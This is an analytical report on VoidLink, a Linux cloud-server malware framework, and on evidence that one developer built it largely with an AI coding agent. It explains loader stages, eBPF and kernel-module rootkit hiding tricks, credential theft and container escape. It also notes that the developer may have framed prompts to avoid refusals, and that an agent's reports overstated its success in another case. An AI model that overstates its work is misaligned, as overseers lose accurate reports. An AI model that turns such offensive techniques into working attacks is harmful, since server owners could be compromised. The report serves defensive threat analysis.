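# VoidLink: a Linux malware framework for cloud servers, built largely with an AI coding agent

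## December 2025 to mid-January 2026: the malware is found and taken for a team's work

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux cloud servers, a set of malicious programs and control tools that work together and that a developer can extend. Researchers at the security company Check Point found it in December 2025. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, described it as the work of several skilled developers. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded from the developer's own project files that one person had probably built it with a coding agent, an AI model that writes, runs, tests and revises code from written instructions. It also concluded that the developer had reached a working version in about a week.

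An attacker who has broken into a server usually wants to keep access and control it remotely, so they install an implant, a program that runs on the compromised machine and carries out instructions. The implant receives these instructions from a command-and-control (C2) server and sends back whatever it collects. A plugin is a small add-on that gives the implant an extra ability, such as copying saved passwords. The operator is the person who uses the malware against targets, and may or may not be the developer who built it.

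Every program on a Linux machine relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for information about that machine. When an administrator lists the running processes, for example, the list comes from the kernel. A rootkit is software that alters this information to hide the attacker's files, processes and network connections from the machine's owner.

Cloud servers are machines that customers rent in a provider's data centre. Much of the software on them runs in containers, isolated environments that tools such as Docker and Kubernetes create and manage. Most cloud servers run Linux. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, more than two-thirds of customers' processor cores run it, according to company figures in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Pushes Further into Linux with Azure Linux 4* (2026). Cloud servers hold business data and credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other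 machines. Defenders often watch these servers less closely than office computers. Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux*, a primer on rootkits, describes production Linux systems as often lacking specialised monitoring, and Group-IB, another security company, found the same of older Linux servers.

### The samples

Check Point's researchers first found VoidLink as a small cluster of Linux programs unlike any they had seen before. A compiled copy had reached VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, by about 4 December, and their research started there. Many of the programs still held debug symbols, the names of functions and variables that a compiler leaves in a program to help its author trace faults. Malware developers normally remove these because they make the program much easier to analyse. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published by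 the cloud security company on 16 January, draws much of its detail about the framework's structure and internal names from one sample with its symbols intact.

Check Point Research took the symbols as a sign that the builds were unfinished. Differences between the samples also suggested that the developers were working quickly towards a tool for wider use. The developers themselves named the framework VoidLink.

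### Loader, core and control panel

To use VoidLink's loader, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. According to Sysdig, the first program is 9 kilobytes. It takes the name of a routine kernel process, fetches a second 9-kilobyte program from the C2 server and runs it from memory. The second program then fetches the implant, which is 1.2 megabytes in the variant Sysdig examined, and can resume the download if the connection breaks. The implant also runs from memory, so neither of the later stages has to exist as a file on disk, and a scanner that inspects files has little to find.

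The implant's core keeps it stable, handles communication and assigns tasks. *VoidLink*, Downing's analysis for the security company Ontinue, identifies four modules that load at the start: one to distribute commands, one for stealth, one to inject code into other processes and one to detect debuggers, which analysts use to step through a running program. The developers wrote the core in Zig, an uncommon programming language. Sysdig considers the choice deliberate, since Zig programs need no supporting software on the victim's machine and security tools have rarely had to recognise them.

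The operator works from a Chinese-language web page, using it to build new implants and choose their abilities, how stealthy they are and how often they contact the C2 server. The operator can change all of these settings while an implant is running. The page also lets the operator send plugins to victims and add new ones they have written. The implant loads plugins into memory while it runs, and they use functions in the core for reading files or opening network connections. Check Point compared the arrangement to Cobalt Strike, a legitimate product that security teams use to rehearse attacks. *VoidLink*, Check Point's plain-language companion post, notes that ransomware groups have widely abused Cobalt Strike.

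The panel offered 37 plugins under seven headings: tools, anti-forensics, reconnaissance, containers, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine), lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and "others". Check Point described 35 plugin files one by one. Sorted by function, they divide like this:

| Purpose | Files | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | List users, processes, disks, open ports and neighbouring machines |
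| Credential theft | 7 | Collect login keys, password hashes, browser passwords and other stored secrets |
| Remote control and spread | 5 | Open a remote terminal, manage files, tunnel traffic, try to log in to other known machines |
| Containers | 3 | Explore a Kubernetes cluster and look for ways out of a container |
| Persistence | 3 | Start the implant again after a reboot or alongside other programs |
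| Covering tracks | 3 | Edit logs and command histories, falsify file dates |
| Other | 2 | One exploit and one test file |

The number of plugins slightly overstates what the malware can do. Three plugins have both an ordinary and a "stealth" version, a fourth has two nearly identical versions, one does nothing, and one cannot work. That leaves 29 distinct abilities, which is still a lot for malware that nobody had seen before December.

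### Cloud functions and stolen credentials

On a new machine, the implant checks which cloud provider hosts it. It can recognise five providers (Amazon Web Services, or AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud), and the developers planned to add Huawei, DigitalOcean and Vultr. Each provider runs a metadata service at an internal address, where a rented server can look up facts about itself. VoidLink queries this service for details such as the server's region and type.

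The implant also checks whether it is inside a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. One plugin looks for ways to escape from a Docker container to the machine underneath, and another looks for mistakes in a Kubernetes set-up that would give the intruder more rights. Sysdig found this combination particularly worrying because many cloud systems rely mainly on containers to confine a breach.

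VoidLink collects the keys administrators use to log in to servers, browser passwords and cookies, Kubernetes tokens, and secrets in environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts). It also takes stored logins for Git, where most programmers keep their source code. Check Point inferred from the theft of Git logins that software engineers might be a target, either for espionage or for a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software before its maker ships it to customers.

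### Caution where someone is watching

At launch, the implant checks the machine for security products and extra kernel protections, calculates a risk score and chooses an evasion strategy for other modules to follow. For example, a scan for open ports runs more slowly when the risk is high. Another component profiles the machine's normal activity and times the implant's contacts with the C2 server to blend in, accounting for working hours and quiet periods.

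Sysdig listed eleven security products and tools that VoidLink looks for, including CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sysdig's own free tool. The check for the free tool would miss Sysdig's commercial product because it runs under a different process name.

The timing values that Sysdig recovered from the program don't fit its design well. When VoidLink finds a security product, it enters a mode labelled "paranoid", with a base delay between contacts of about one second and a maximum of five. When it finds none, it enters "aggressive" mode, with a base delay of about four seconds and a maximum of one. A base delay longer than its own maximum makes no sense, so either the developer confused the numbers or Sysdig misread what one of them controls. VoidLink clearly has a cautious mode, but it is unclear how much caution the mode adds to its contacts with the C2 server.

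### Three kinds of rootkit

VoidLink can hide in three ways, depending mainly on the version of the victim's kernel. The simplest method works outside the kernel by making Linux load the attacker's library before the standard one, so that ordinary programs call falsified versions of standard functions. Elastic Security Labs explains that such rootkits are easy to deploy but also easier to detect and remove. The second method uses a kernel module, which is code loaded into the kernel itself. This gives much deeper control, but well-secured systems may refuse a module that lacks a valid signature. The newest method abuses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel without loading a module, so scanners that look only for modules miss it.

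According to Check Point, VoidLink uses the library method on kernels older than version 4.0, a kernel module from 4.0 onwards, and eBPF from 5.5 onwards where the kernel supports it. Downing reports much the same. Sysdig instead found a module on older kernels, a module and eBPF together on 5.x, and eBPF on 6.x. VoidLink existed in several variants, so the analysts may have described different ones.

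VoidLink uses a kernel module and eBPF together to hide network connections from both netstat and ss, two common tools that administrators use to list them. The tools get their information from the kernel by different routes. In leaked rootkit code, which Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examines in detail, the kernel module hides processes, files and the connections that netstat would show, while an eBPF program alters the reply that ss receives. The developers first tried to do both jobs in the module, but a comment in the code says they changed this because the eBPF version was more stable.

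An operator can also control the rootkit through specially marked ping packets, the small messages a computer sends to check whether another is reachable. This still works when a firewall blocks the implant's normal connection to the C2 server.

### Disguised traffic and self-deletion

The implant encrypts its traffic and disguises it as ordinary web use. It can hide requests and stolen files in what appear to be images, web-page code or calls to an online service. VoidLink can use several web protocols, and can also carry data in ping messages or DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses.

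Other functions make the implant harder to study. It can keep parts of its code encrypted in memory until they run, and it checks for debuggers and monitoring tools. If it detects tampering, it deletes itself. The anti-forensic modules clear command histories, login records and system logs, and they overwrite deleted files with random data so that investigators cannot recover them.

### A rootkit compiled for each victim

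Sysdig's main discovery was that the C2 server compiles kernel rootkits to match the victim's kernel version. The smaller of the two implant variants that Sysdig compared contains no rootkit. It sends the kernel version to the server, which sends back the compiled rootkit.

This addresses an old difficulty for attackers. A kernel module has to fit the kernel that loads it, and Linux servers run many different kernels. Peter Kálnai, a malware analyst at Avast, said in iTnews' *Trojan targeting Linux systems could be amassing DDoS 'army'* that a Linux rootkit "needs to agree with the versions of the victims' operating systems". A rootkit that mishandles the kernel's memory can crash the machine and draw the attention the attacker wants to avoid.

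Earlier malware dealt with differences between kernel versions in several ways. Krasue, a remote-access program used against telecommunications companies in Thailand, carried seven compiled copies of its rootkit. Group-IB found that they covered only the old 2.6 and 3.10 kernel series. Drovorub, a Linux toolset that the NSA and the FBI exposed in 2020, had a single compiled module, according to Sysdig, so it worked on few kernels. Diamorphine, an open-source rootkit, has to be compiled on the victim's machine, which fails if the machine has no compiler.

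Compiling on the C2 server avoids these limits. The implant stays small, the victim's machine needs no build tools, and the developer can improve the rootkit without replacing implants already in place. The server can also keep compiled copies for common kernels. Sysdig also found a larger, 1.9-megabyte variant that carries both the rootkit's source code and compiled copies. It first tries to compile the rootkit on the victim's machine and uses the compiled copies if that fails.

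The server-side method had a close precedent, although Sysdig called it "never-before-seen". Microsoft (2022) had described nearly the same procedure in XorDdos, a Linux trojan that gathers machines to flood websites with traffic. An installation script for XorDdos identifies the victim's kernel and requests a matching rootkit from the attacker's server. If the server has none, the script uploads the victim's kernel headers, the definition files a compiler needs, and the server builds the rootkit from them. The security company FireEye had reported in 2015 that attackers were compiling XorDdos on demand from victims' kernel headers, according to SecurityWeek.

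VoidLink's version is tidier. Its request contains the kernel version and a few facts about the victim's build tools, so the server presumably already has the headers. The server can also return eBPF programs as well as modules. But the idea was public and about ten years old, so it is weaker evidence of an unusually inventive team than Sysdig's wording implied.

### What did not work

Several parts of VoidLink were unfinished or broken. Check Point found that its mesh networking was only partly implemented. In a mesh, infected machines pass traffic to one another so that a machine without internet access can still receive orders. Cisco Talos, the security research group that later reported victims, lists the mesh among VoidLink's capabilities. The developers may have finished it by then, or Talos may have described the design.

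One plugin was an exploit for Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022 that lets an intruder with limited rights take full control of a machine. Someone had compiled the exploit for a Mac, and Check Point judged that it would not work. Another plugin was a test file with no function. Two more had "hello" in their names, like a programmer's first exercise, and recorded little beyond the machine's name and the current user.

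Downing noticed a stranger gap in how VoidLink gets access to AWS. A server on AWS can hold a role, a set of permissions for which the metadata service issues temporary credentials. VoidLink queries that service for the server's region and type but never requests the credentials, which is surprising in malware designed for the cloud from the start. It depends instead on keys left in environment variables, and a carefully run server may have none.

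The malware also had smaller flaws. Sysdig found that the command numbers for hiding a process and hiding a port are swapped between two of the rootkit's control channels, and concluded that the two pieces of code were developed separately. Downing found verbose debug messages still in the implant. Any of this could appear in an early build by a competent team, and Check Point had said from the start that the malware was a work in progress.

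### The first assessment

Check Point attributed VoidLink to "Chinese-affiliated developers" without specifying the exact affiliation. The operator's panel was in Chinese, and the samples appeared to come from a Chinese-affiliated development environment. Sysdig added that the rootkit's source code contained fluent, technically precise comments in Chinese and that the C2 server was hosted on Alibaba Cloud in China. Language and hosting are reasonable evidence of the developers' background but poor evidence of who employed them or of any link to a state.

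Check Point found VoidLink's purpose harder to judge. The overall design and thorough documentation suggested a commercial product, perhaps a testing tool for security teams, or something made for the criminal market or a single customer. Check Point had seen no infections. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments* repeated these judgements almost unchanged, including Check Point's view that the developers were highly skilled.

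That reading was reasonable given what the samples contained. The framework combined Zig, C and Go with a web control panel built in React, and its rootkits required detailed knowledge of how the Linux kernel changes between versions. It had a working C2 server and dozens of plugins, and it kept gaining abilities while the researchers watched. In its companion post, Check Point described planning and investment typical of professional attackers, and Check Point Research later recalled that VoidLink had looked like a larger effort by an advanced actor. On 16 January, Sysdig already thought AI had probably helped, but it credited the architecture and security expertise to a skilled human. Check Point had published no direct evidence of how many people were involved. It inferred a group from the amount and variety of the work, which until then would have been too much for one person to produce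 at that speed.

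## From 20 January 2026: leaked files point to one developer and an AI coding agent

While tracking VoidLink, Check Point Research also watched the servers its developer used. The developer had left a directory open on one of them, so anyone on the internet could list and download its contents. Through this and other mistakes, Check Point obtained much of VoidLink's source code, along with planning documents, test reports and files that the developer's programming tools generated.

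The documents contained schedules and designs for three teams of programmers and more than 30 weeks of work, but the researchers had watched VoidLink gain abilities much faster than the schedule allowed. On 20 January, they published their conclusions that an AI model had written the schedule, that the three teams existed only on paper, and that one person had probably used the plan to direct a coding agent. A week earlier, Check Point had taken VoidLink's thorough documentation as a hint that someone meant to sell it, but that thoroughness now looked typical of a language model's output.

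### What the files recorded

TRAE is a programming environment made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and TRAE SOLO is its paid coding agent. TRAE automatically saves helper files that preserve key parts of the user's instructions. The developer appears to have copied these files to the server with the source code. Check Point Research had a Chinese-language instruction document from the start of the project, but not the full conversation between the developer and the agent. It also had eleven folders of planning documents, including designs, coding standards, research notes on eBPF, progress reports, bug analyses and test results.

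These files are much better evidence than the style of the code. An analyst who has only a compiled program must guess how its author worked from habits such as tidy formatting, which a careful programmer or an automatic formatting tool can also produce. TRAE itself generates the helper files, so finding one beside the source code ties the tool directly to the project. Check Point also compared the source code with the written coding standards. The conventions, the structure and even the comments at the top of source files matched so closely that the researchers saw little room for doubt.

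The leaked files show what the developer asked for, but not which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote or corrected. Many of the files are dated, but an inaccurate computer clock or the copying process could have made those dates wrong.

Investigators rarely get material like this. In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware on a device inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls the case unusual because the attacker left the development files where analysts could examine them. In many other incidents, according to Sophos, the data that security products record shows no sign of AI assistance.

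### A specification first, then the code

Check Point Research called the developer's method spec-driven development. The developer writes a detailed specification of what the software must do, turns it into a plan, and breaks the plan into tasks before a coding agent starts to implement them. Having fixed documents to follow helps the agent make separate pieces of a large program fit together. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), most people on criminal forums instead ask a model for malware much as they would type a query into a search engine.

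VoidLink's developer started from existing material. The instruction document refers to a small codebase and a text file on C2 architecture, which probably held the basic design. The developer asked TRAE to break this material into components and produce an architecture summary and a technical roadmap. Check Point thought the developer might have framed these opening instructions partly to avoid refusals, although planning first may just have been more efficient.

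It is unclear whether the developer's text file was a rough sketch, in which case the model supplied most of VoidLink's architecture, or a mature design that the model mainly filled in. Check Point describes the starting point as a "thin skeleton" and says the code was later rewritten from end to end, which suggests a rough sketch but doesn't prove it.

The resulting plan assigned the work to a Core team programming in Zig (used for the implant), an Arsenal team in C (the plugins) and a Backend team in Go (the C2 server). These teams do not seem to have existed, but the division split the project into parts that an agent could work on separately, while shared documents fixed the message formats and interfaces between them. The plan also came with a rulebook for writing and maintaining the code.

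Implementation then went in sprints, short blocks of work that each end with something usable. Each sprint had a list of features and acceptance criteria, the conditions that the code must meet before the sprint counts as finished. At the end of a sprint, a developer can save a working copy to return to if the agent breaks something later, test the program by hand, and adjust the specification before the next sprint. Check Point Research compared the developer's role to that of a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what to build and whether the result is acceptable.

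### Dates and line counts

The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025 and sets out 20 weeks of sprints. Later material presents the project as 30 weeks of work. A test report dated 4 December describes a working build with more than 88,000 lines of code. A compiled copy had reached VirusTotal by about the same date, which is outside evidence that a build existed.

The average over the seven days from 27 November to 4 December is about 12,600 lines of code a day. Over 30 five-day weeks, the same code would average fewer than 600 lines a day for all three teams together.

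That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the 30-week figure comes from the AI-written plan and no human team ever worked on VoidLink for that long. According to Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, the model planned the project as if people would carry it out, then did the work itself. The estimate also grew by half between the first plan and the later material. In its January report, Check Point Research said only that the work "was presented as" a 30-week effort. By March, it was describing 30 weeks across three teams as what the project would normally have taken, though nobody had measured that. A team of experienced malware developers might have needed much more or much less time than the plan allowed.

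The line count also probably includes comments and tests, and it may include some of the code the developer started with. It comes from a project report that the agent may have written, and agents can overstate what they have achieved. In the May 2026 case, the agents' documentation reported nearly complete success at evading security products, but Sophos found that the evidence didn't fully support this. Check Point was in a better position to check the VoidLink figure because it had much of the source code.

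Accounts also differ on how long development took. Check Point uses both "a week" and "less than a week". Sophos, citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives six days. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* gives four weeks, apparently for the whole period in which researchers saw VoidLink develop. The shorter figures refer only to the first working version. Check Point Research saw the developer add components and set up C2 servers over time, so the week doesn't cover everything in the framework it described in mid-January.

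### Check Point's replication

To test whether the documents could have produced VoidLink, Check Point Research gave them to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE. The researchers didn't need the paid SOLO agent because the design work was already done. They had the model implement the specification sprint by sprint, following the original coding rules and feature lists and writing tests for each feature. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The choice of model still affected the code's quality and style, but the specifications were detailed enough to leave little room for interpretation.

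The replication shows that a coding agent can follow these specifications. This matters because long planning documents are easy to generate and might have been useless in practice. The replication is much weaker evidence of how long the original took, because Check Point skipped the design stage and did not report how many hours its own version took or whether it completed the whole framework.

The resemblance is also weaker evidence of AI authorship than the helper files and the speed of development. A human team following the same detailed specifications might have written code similar to VoidLink's.

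### What analysts could see without the leak

Sysdig had suspected AI from the code alone. In its analysis of 16 January, four days before Check Point described the leak, it put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. The following week, The Hacker News (2026) quoted Sysdig's evidence and main conclusion as already published, which confirms that the assessment came before the leak report. The Hacker News didn't quote the percentage, so the only evidence for that figure's date is Sysdig's page, which carries its original date and no notice of a later amendment.

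Sysdig gave four signs of AI assistance:

- Debug messages had exactly the same format in every module.
- Templates for fake web responses used the placeholder name "John Doe", which is common in the examples that language models learn from.
- Component names uniformly ended in "v3".
- Structured responses filled in every possible field, as a template would.

None of these signs is strong evidence alone. Programmers used "John Doe" long before language models existed, although it is a slightly odd choice in a project whose comments are in Chinese. The "v3" ending appears on 33 of the 35 plugin files that Check Point Research listed, and it may just mean they were built for the third version of VoidLink's plugin interface. The consistent formatting is more suggestive, particularly because it spans several programming languages, but a shared template could also explain it. Sysdig didn't say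 how it arrived at 70–80%, or how often the same signs appear in malware that people wrote without AI.

Sysdig had credited the architecture and security expertise to a skilled human, partly because of the precise Chinese comments, and thought the developer had used AI for routine code. The leak pointed to a larger role for AI, since the model had helped plan the project and had written most of the code. The comments were weak evidence of human expertise because language models also write fluent technical Chinese. Elastic Security Labs later took tutorial-like comments in leaked rootkit code as a sign of AI.

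Downing's analysis for Ontinue came out on 9 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*. Downing found that the implant labels the steps of its start-up sequence as phases numbered up to 8, but there is no phase 7 and two functions are called phase 5. He thought a model had probably written the steps in response to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbering consistent. He also pointed to long rows of equals signs used as separators, formal status messages and the leftover debug logging.

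The numbering is a good clue, though people also misnumber steps when they add and remove them. The logging is weaker evidence. Downing argued that professional malware developers remove such material from a finished product, but his sample was one of those that Check Point had listed on 13 January and believed were unfinished builds. His analysis is also less independent than Sysdig's, because he was writing three weeks after Check Point published its conclusion.

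In March, Check Point Research wrote that the AI involvement had been "invisible" until the developer's mistake exposed it. That was true of Check Point's own first analysis, but Sysdig had judged AI assistance likely before the leak report. The code hadn't revealed how much of the work AI had done. Check Point's advice to assume AI involvement by default makes sense, because the alternative is to rely on clues that a more careful developer could remove.

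### How closely the developer checked the work

Check Point and Downing judged the code's quality quite differently. Check Point Research said VoidLink met "a notably high engineering standard", and in its March digest called the results indistinguishable from a professional team's work. It described the developer as directing, reviewing and refining while the agent did the programming. Downing agreed that the implant was technically capable, but saw "minimal human review" and little oversight of its development.

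Check Point and Downing were partly looking at different things. Check Point was impressed by the architecture, the range of functions and the match between specification and code. Downing was looking at details that a specification might never mention, such as the two phase 5s in the start-up sequence. An acceptance test can confirm that the sequence works without anyone noticing the duplicate.

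Downing probably has the better case on the amount of review, though. Check Point's January report describes what a developer can do between sprints, such as manual testing and refining the documents, but gives little direct evidence of how carefully this developer did so. Known faults, such as the exploit compiled for a Mac and the swapped command numbers, also suggest that the review was light.

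If the agent wrote 88,000 lines in seven days, a person working 12 hours a day would have had to read more than 17 lines a minute, without a break, to see each line once. The developer could have tested the program's behaviour and read selected parts closely, but it isn't credible that they carefully reviewed the whole codebase in that week.

### AI authorship, one developer, one week

News coverage usually combined three claims into a single finding: that one person built VoidLink, used AI to do it, and finished in a week. The evidence for these claims is not equally strong.

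There is good evidence that AI wrote most of the code. The helper files show that the developer used TRAE, the source code follows the AI-written standards, and the pace of development would be very hard to explain without AI. The traces that Sysdig and Downing found are also consistent with this. Check Point Research's phrase "almost entirely" is a reasonable judgement, but the exact share is unknown.

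The claim that one person directed the work is plausible but has much less evidence to support it. The best evidence for a large group disappeared when the three teams turned out to be part of an AI-written plan, but two or three people could still have shared a server and a set of project files. Check Point's January research report and companion post said a single individual was "likely" responsible. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told The Hacker News that it "appears to be a single actor". By March, Check Point Research said without qualification that a single developer had built VoidLink, but it gave no new evidence about the number of people. Cisco Talos, by contrast, wrote that development seemed to be split into teams.

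The leaked files support the one-week claim only as the approximate time between the first dated plan and a working build. The developer already had a design document and some code on 27 November and kept adding to the framework after 4 December, so the files don't show that VoidLink went from an idea to a finished framework in a week. The time spent on the earlier material is unknown, and Cisco Talos soon reported victims from as early as September.

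## February and March 2026: earlier victims and leaked rootkit code complicate the one-week account

On 10 February, three weeks after Check Point Research described the leaked plans, Cisco Talos reported that intruders it labelled UAT-9921 had used VoidLink against organisations from September 2025 to January 2026. The first intrusion came about two months before the earliest leaked plan.

Check Point hadn't seen any infections when it first described VoidLink, and the copy on VirusTotal didn't prove that there were any. Check Point's researchers explained on the podcast Cybersecurity Today that malware developers often upload their own programs to find out how many antivirus products detect them.

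### How UAT-9921 worked

Talos has high confidence that UAT-9921 broke into servers either by using login details it already had or by exploiting known flaws in how Apache Dubbo unpacks the data it receives. Dubbo is open-source Java software that lets the parts of a large application call one another, and the flaws allow an outsider to run code on the server. Talos also saw hints that some break-ins began with malicious documents, but it obtained no samples of the documents.

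The intruders then installed the VoidLink implant. They also set up VoidLink C2 servers on compromised machines and used the implant to hide those servers. They ran Fscan, a free scanning tool, through a relay on the compromised server to find more machines. Most of the victims Talos describes were technology companies, and some were in financial services. UAT-9921 scanned blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, so Talos doubted that it was choosing particular targets. Talos doesn't give the number of victims or say what the intruders took.

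These are ordinary methods, and Talos saw no sign that UAT-9921 used AI tools during its intrusions. But Talos could easily have missed some kinds of use, such as an operator asking a chatbot for advice on their own computer, which leaves no trace on the victim's server.

Talos believes with medium confidence that UAT-9921 has been active since at least 2019, though not necessarily with VoidLink. Talos doesn't explain how it arrived at that date. If the date is right, VoidLink was a recent addition to an experienced intruder's tools.

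### Audit logs and user roles

Talos called VoidLink "defense contractor grade" because it records every action for later audit and has three user roles (SuperAdmin, Operator and Viewer). Talos said similar frameworks rarely have such roles, which are crucial when an operation needs legal and corporate oversight. Because of these features, Talos couldn't rule out that the intrusions were red-team exercises, in which an organisation hires people to attack it and test its defences.

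Audit logs and user roles are weaker evidence of a professional customer in VoidLink than they would be in malware designed without AI. Business software commonly has both, so a model planning a control panel might include them without being asked. In the first instructions, the developer also requested an overview of legal risk and compliance, although Check Point Research doubted the request was sincere. Check Point had already mistaken AI-written documentation for a sign of a commercial product, and Talos may have made a similar mistake.

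The scanning also fits poorly with an authorised test. Testers normally agree in advance which machines they may attack, but UAT-9921 scanned widely, both inside and outside its victims' networks. The victims would know whether they had commissioned a test, but Talos doesn't say whether it asked them.

### Version 1.0 and version 2.0

Talos thought its findings and Check Point's could both be right if the leaked documents cover the development of version 2.0 and the earlier victims had encountered version 1.0, which is what it believed had happened. That is plausible, but Talos doesn't describe version 1.0 or explain how it told the two apart. It also calls the victims "VoidLink-related", so it is unclear how closely the malware on their servers in September resembled the later framework.

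The version numbers in the malware don't settle whether the one-week account is right. Check Point's first sample is labelled version 3.0, and most of the plugin names end in "v3". The implant contacts the C2 server through an interface labelled version 2, and the newest rootkit is labelled version 5. The developer may have numbered each component separately, and a language model can give a file a version number when no earlier version exists. One of the two "hello" plugins has no version number, so it may be left over from an older plugin format, but its name doesn't show how old it is.

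Check Point neither accepted nor rejected Talos's account. Pedro Drimel Neto, its head of malware analysis, told The Hacker News (2026) that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September or of the group's activity since 2019. He added that it couldn't verify activity outside its own data. In its digest of 29 March, Check Point Research repeated that development had taken less than a week and didn't mention the earlier victims Talos had reported.

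If Talos is right about September, the developer probably didn't take VoidLink from concept to working malware in a week. The codebase the developer gave the model at the start may have been version 1.0, but Check Point called it minimal, an odd description of malware that intruders had already used against several organisations. Perhaps version 1.0 was much simpler than its successor, or the developer gave the model only part of it.

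A developer with access to version 1.0 could have learned from months of real use which functions operators needed and which methods failed. The week in late November would then have been spent rewriting and expanding a known design. Talos's findings therefore make that week a poor measure of how long someone starting with only an idea would need. They don't weaken the evidence that AI wrote most of the code, because even a rewrite at that speed would have needed AI.

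Talos didn't dispute the use of AI either. It wrote that a small team would have struggled to meet the "reported development timeline of around two months" without an AI programming environment. It isn't clear where the two-month figure came from, since Check Point had reported about a week.

### Four generations of rootkit

In March, Elastic Security Labs published its analysis of a leaked collection of VoidLink's rootkit source code, compiled kernel modules and scripts. It attributed the collection to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group because of the Chinese comments and the use of Alibaba Cloud. A stronger link is that the collection contains the same comment about eBPF being "more stable" that Sysdig had quoted from a VoidLink sample in January.

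Elastic sorted the code into at least four generations:

| Generation | Main change |
|---|---|
| First | Works on CentOS 7, an old version of Linux, by directly altering the kernel's table of basic functions |
| Second | Works on 5.x kernels, which protect that table better, by misusing the kernel's own tracing tools |
| Third | Accepts settings as it loads and uses a separate eBPF program to hide connections from ss |
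| Fourth | Waits briefly before hiding anything, so that checks made at loading time find nothing, and blocks attempts to stop chosen processes |

Every generation of the rootkit is disguised as a driver for a memory-encryption feature of AMD processors. Many cloud servers have AMD processors, so an administrator might not question it.

Elastic had rarely seen the third generation's combination of a kernel module and an eBPF program in real attacks. Elastic also explained how the eBPF program hides a connection from ss. The kernel sends ss a chain of entries, each beginning with its own length so that ss can find the next one. Because removing an entry would break the chain, the eBPF program overstates the length of the entry before the hidden one, and ss skips the hidden connection as if it were part of the previous entry.

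The developer needed many attempts to get this working. Elastic found ten successive versions of the program, and the early ones, which tried to change the entries inside the kernel, were unreliable. Six versions of another program tried to hide processes in a similar way, but the developer eventually left that job to the kernel module.

### Signs of prompting and testing

The first generation's source file begins with a list of changes in five phases: fixing faults, improving stealth, widening compatibility, improving stability and adding defences. Each change in the code has a phase number and a fix number. Elastic thought each phase came from a separate request to a model. Elastic also found comments explaining steps that any kernel programmer would recognise, the same decorative headings in every file, and notes on abandoned approaches that looked like a model's reasoning about what to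 try next.

A programmer working through a reviewer's list of faults might also number the changes in phases, so the phases alone are modest evidence. The explanatory comments and abandoned approaches strengthen the case. But Elastic already knew Check Point's conclusion when it examined the code, so its judgement isn't fully independent.

Check Point's documents describe orderly sprints, but Elastic's material shows that at least one difficult function took repeated trial and error. Development could still have taken less than a week, a figure Elastic accepted from Check Point, because a coding agent might produce ten versions of a small program in a few hours. Elastic gives no dates for the four generations. The oldest file has "v2" in its name, so an earlier version may be missing from the collection.

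Elastic argued that a person must have tested the code on real systems. The collection contains modules compiled for particular kernels, and a start-up script that finds implants running in memory and has the rootkit hide them. These files are good evidence of testing, but they don't show how much of it a person did, because coding agents can also compile and test programs. Elastic also thought the first generation's careful handling of compiler-renamed functions came from experience on victims' machines. Renamed functions are a familiar problem for kernel programmers, so a model could have learned the solution from public code.

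### Whether the leaked code shows real attacks

Elastic also concluded that someone had used the rootkit against real targets. Its main evidence was two Alibaba Cloud addresses in the usage examples for a script that sends commands to the rootkit by ping.

One of these addresses belongs to VoidLink's own C2 server. Sysdig had identified it in January, and Downing found the same address built into the implant. Elastic's list of technical indicators attributes both addresses to the operator, which conflicts with its description of them as evidence of targets. The developer may have tested the rootkit on their own server.

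The rootkit may also have been on a C2 server to hide the C2 service running there. Talos reported that UAT-9921 used VoidLink to hide C2 servers on compromised machines. By default, the start-up script in Elastic's collection hides the same network port that Sysdig found the C2 server using. This would conceal the C2 service on the server, but it would also conceal an implant's connection to that service on a victim's machine, so the setting doesn't show where the script ran. The C2 server could also have been a hacked machine, which would make it a victim too.

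Elastic doesn't identify the second address beyond the operator label. The evidence that VoidLink had victims therefore comes almost entirely from Talos.

### Who built VoidLink and who used it

Each of these companies saw only part of the case. Check Point had the developer's files but knew of no victims. Talos saw intrusions but published little of the evidence that might connect the intruders to the developer. Elastic had the source code but no reliable record of where anyone had used it.

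The developer and the operator could be the same person. Check Point's researchers said on Cybersecurity Today that they were "pretty much sure" there was only one developer. They also believed the developer worked on a MacBook, which would explain why one exploit was compiled for a Mac. Talos found that UAT-9921's operators had the source code for VoidLink's kernel modules, as well as tools for controlling implants without the C2 server. It inferred from this that the operators knew how the malware worked internally.

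That inference is weaker than it seems, because some copies of VoidLink contain similar material. The larger variant that Sysdig examined contains the rootkit's source code, and Sysdig also found a complete script inside the malware for controlling the rootkit by ping. An operator who received such a copy could have had both without knowing the developer. Talos may have seen other code or tools, but it doesn't describe them in enough detail to tell.

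A developer supplying an established group would fit Talos's dates well, because the group could have used other tools since 2019 and adopted VoidLink in 2025. User roles would also be more useful to several operators than to one person, if the developer chose them deliberately. In its first report, Check Point Research suggested that VoidLink might be a product for a single customer. But none of the companies reports finding an advertisement, a sale or a payment.

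Other hints of a group are ambiguous. The ping-control script has a mode for finding a rootkit again after someone has changed its access settings. Elastic mentions that a "previous operator" might have changed them, but one person who forgot the settings could need the same feature. Talos remarked that development seemed to be split into teams, but that impression may come from the AI-written plan, which gave three imaginary teams the same three programming languages that Talos lists.

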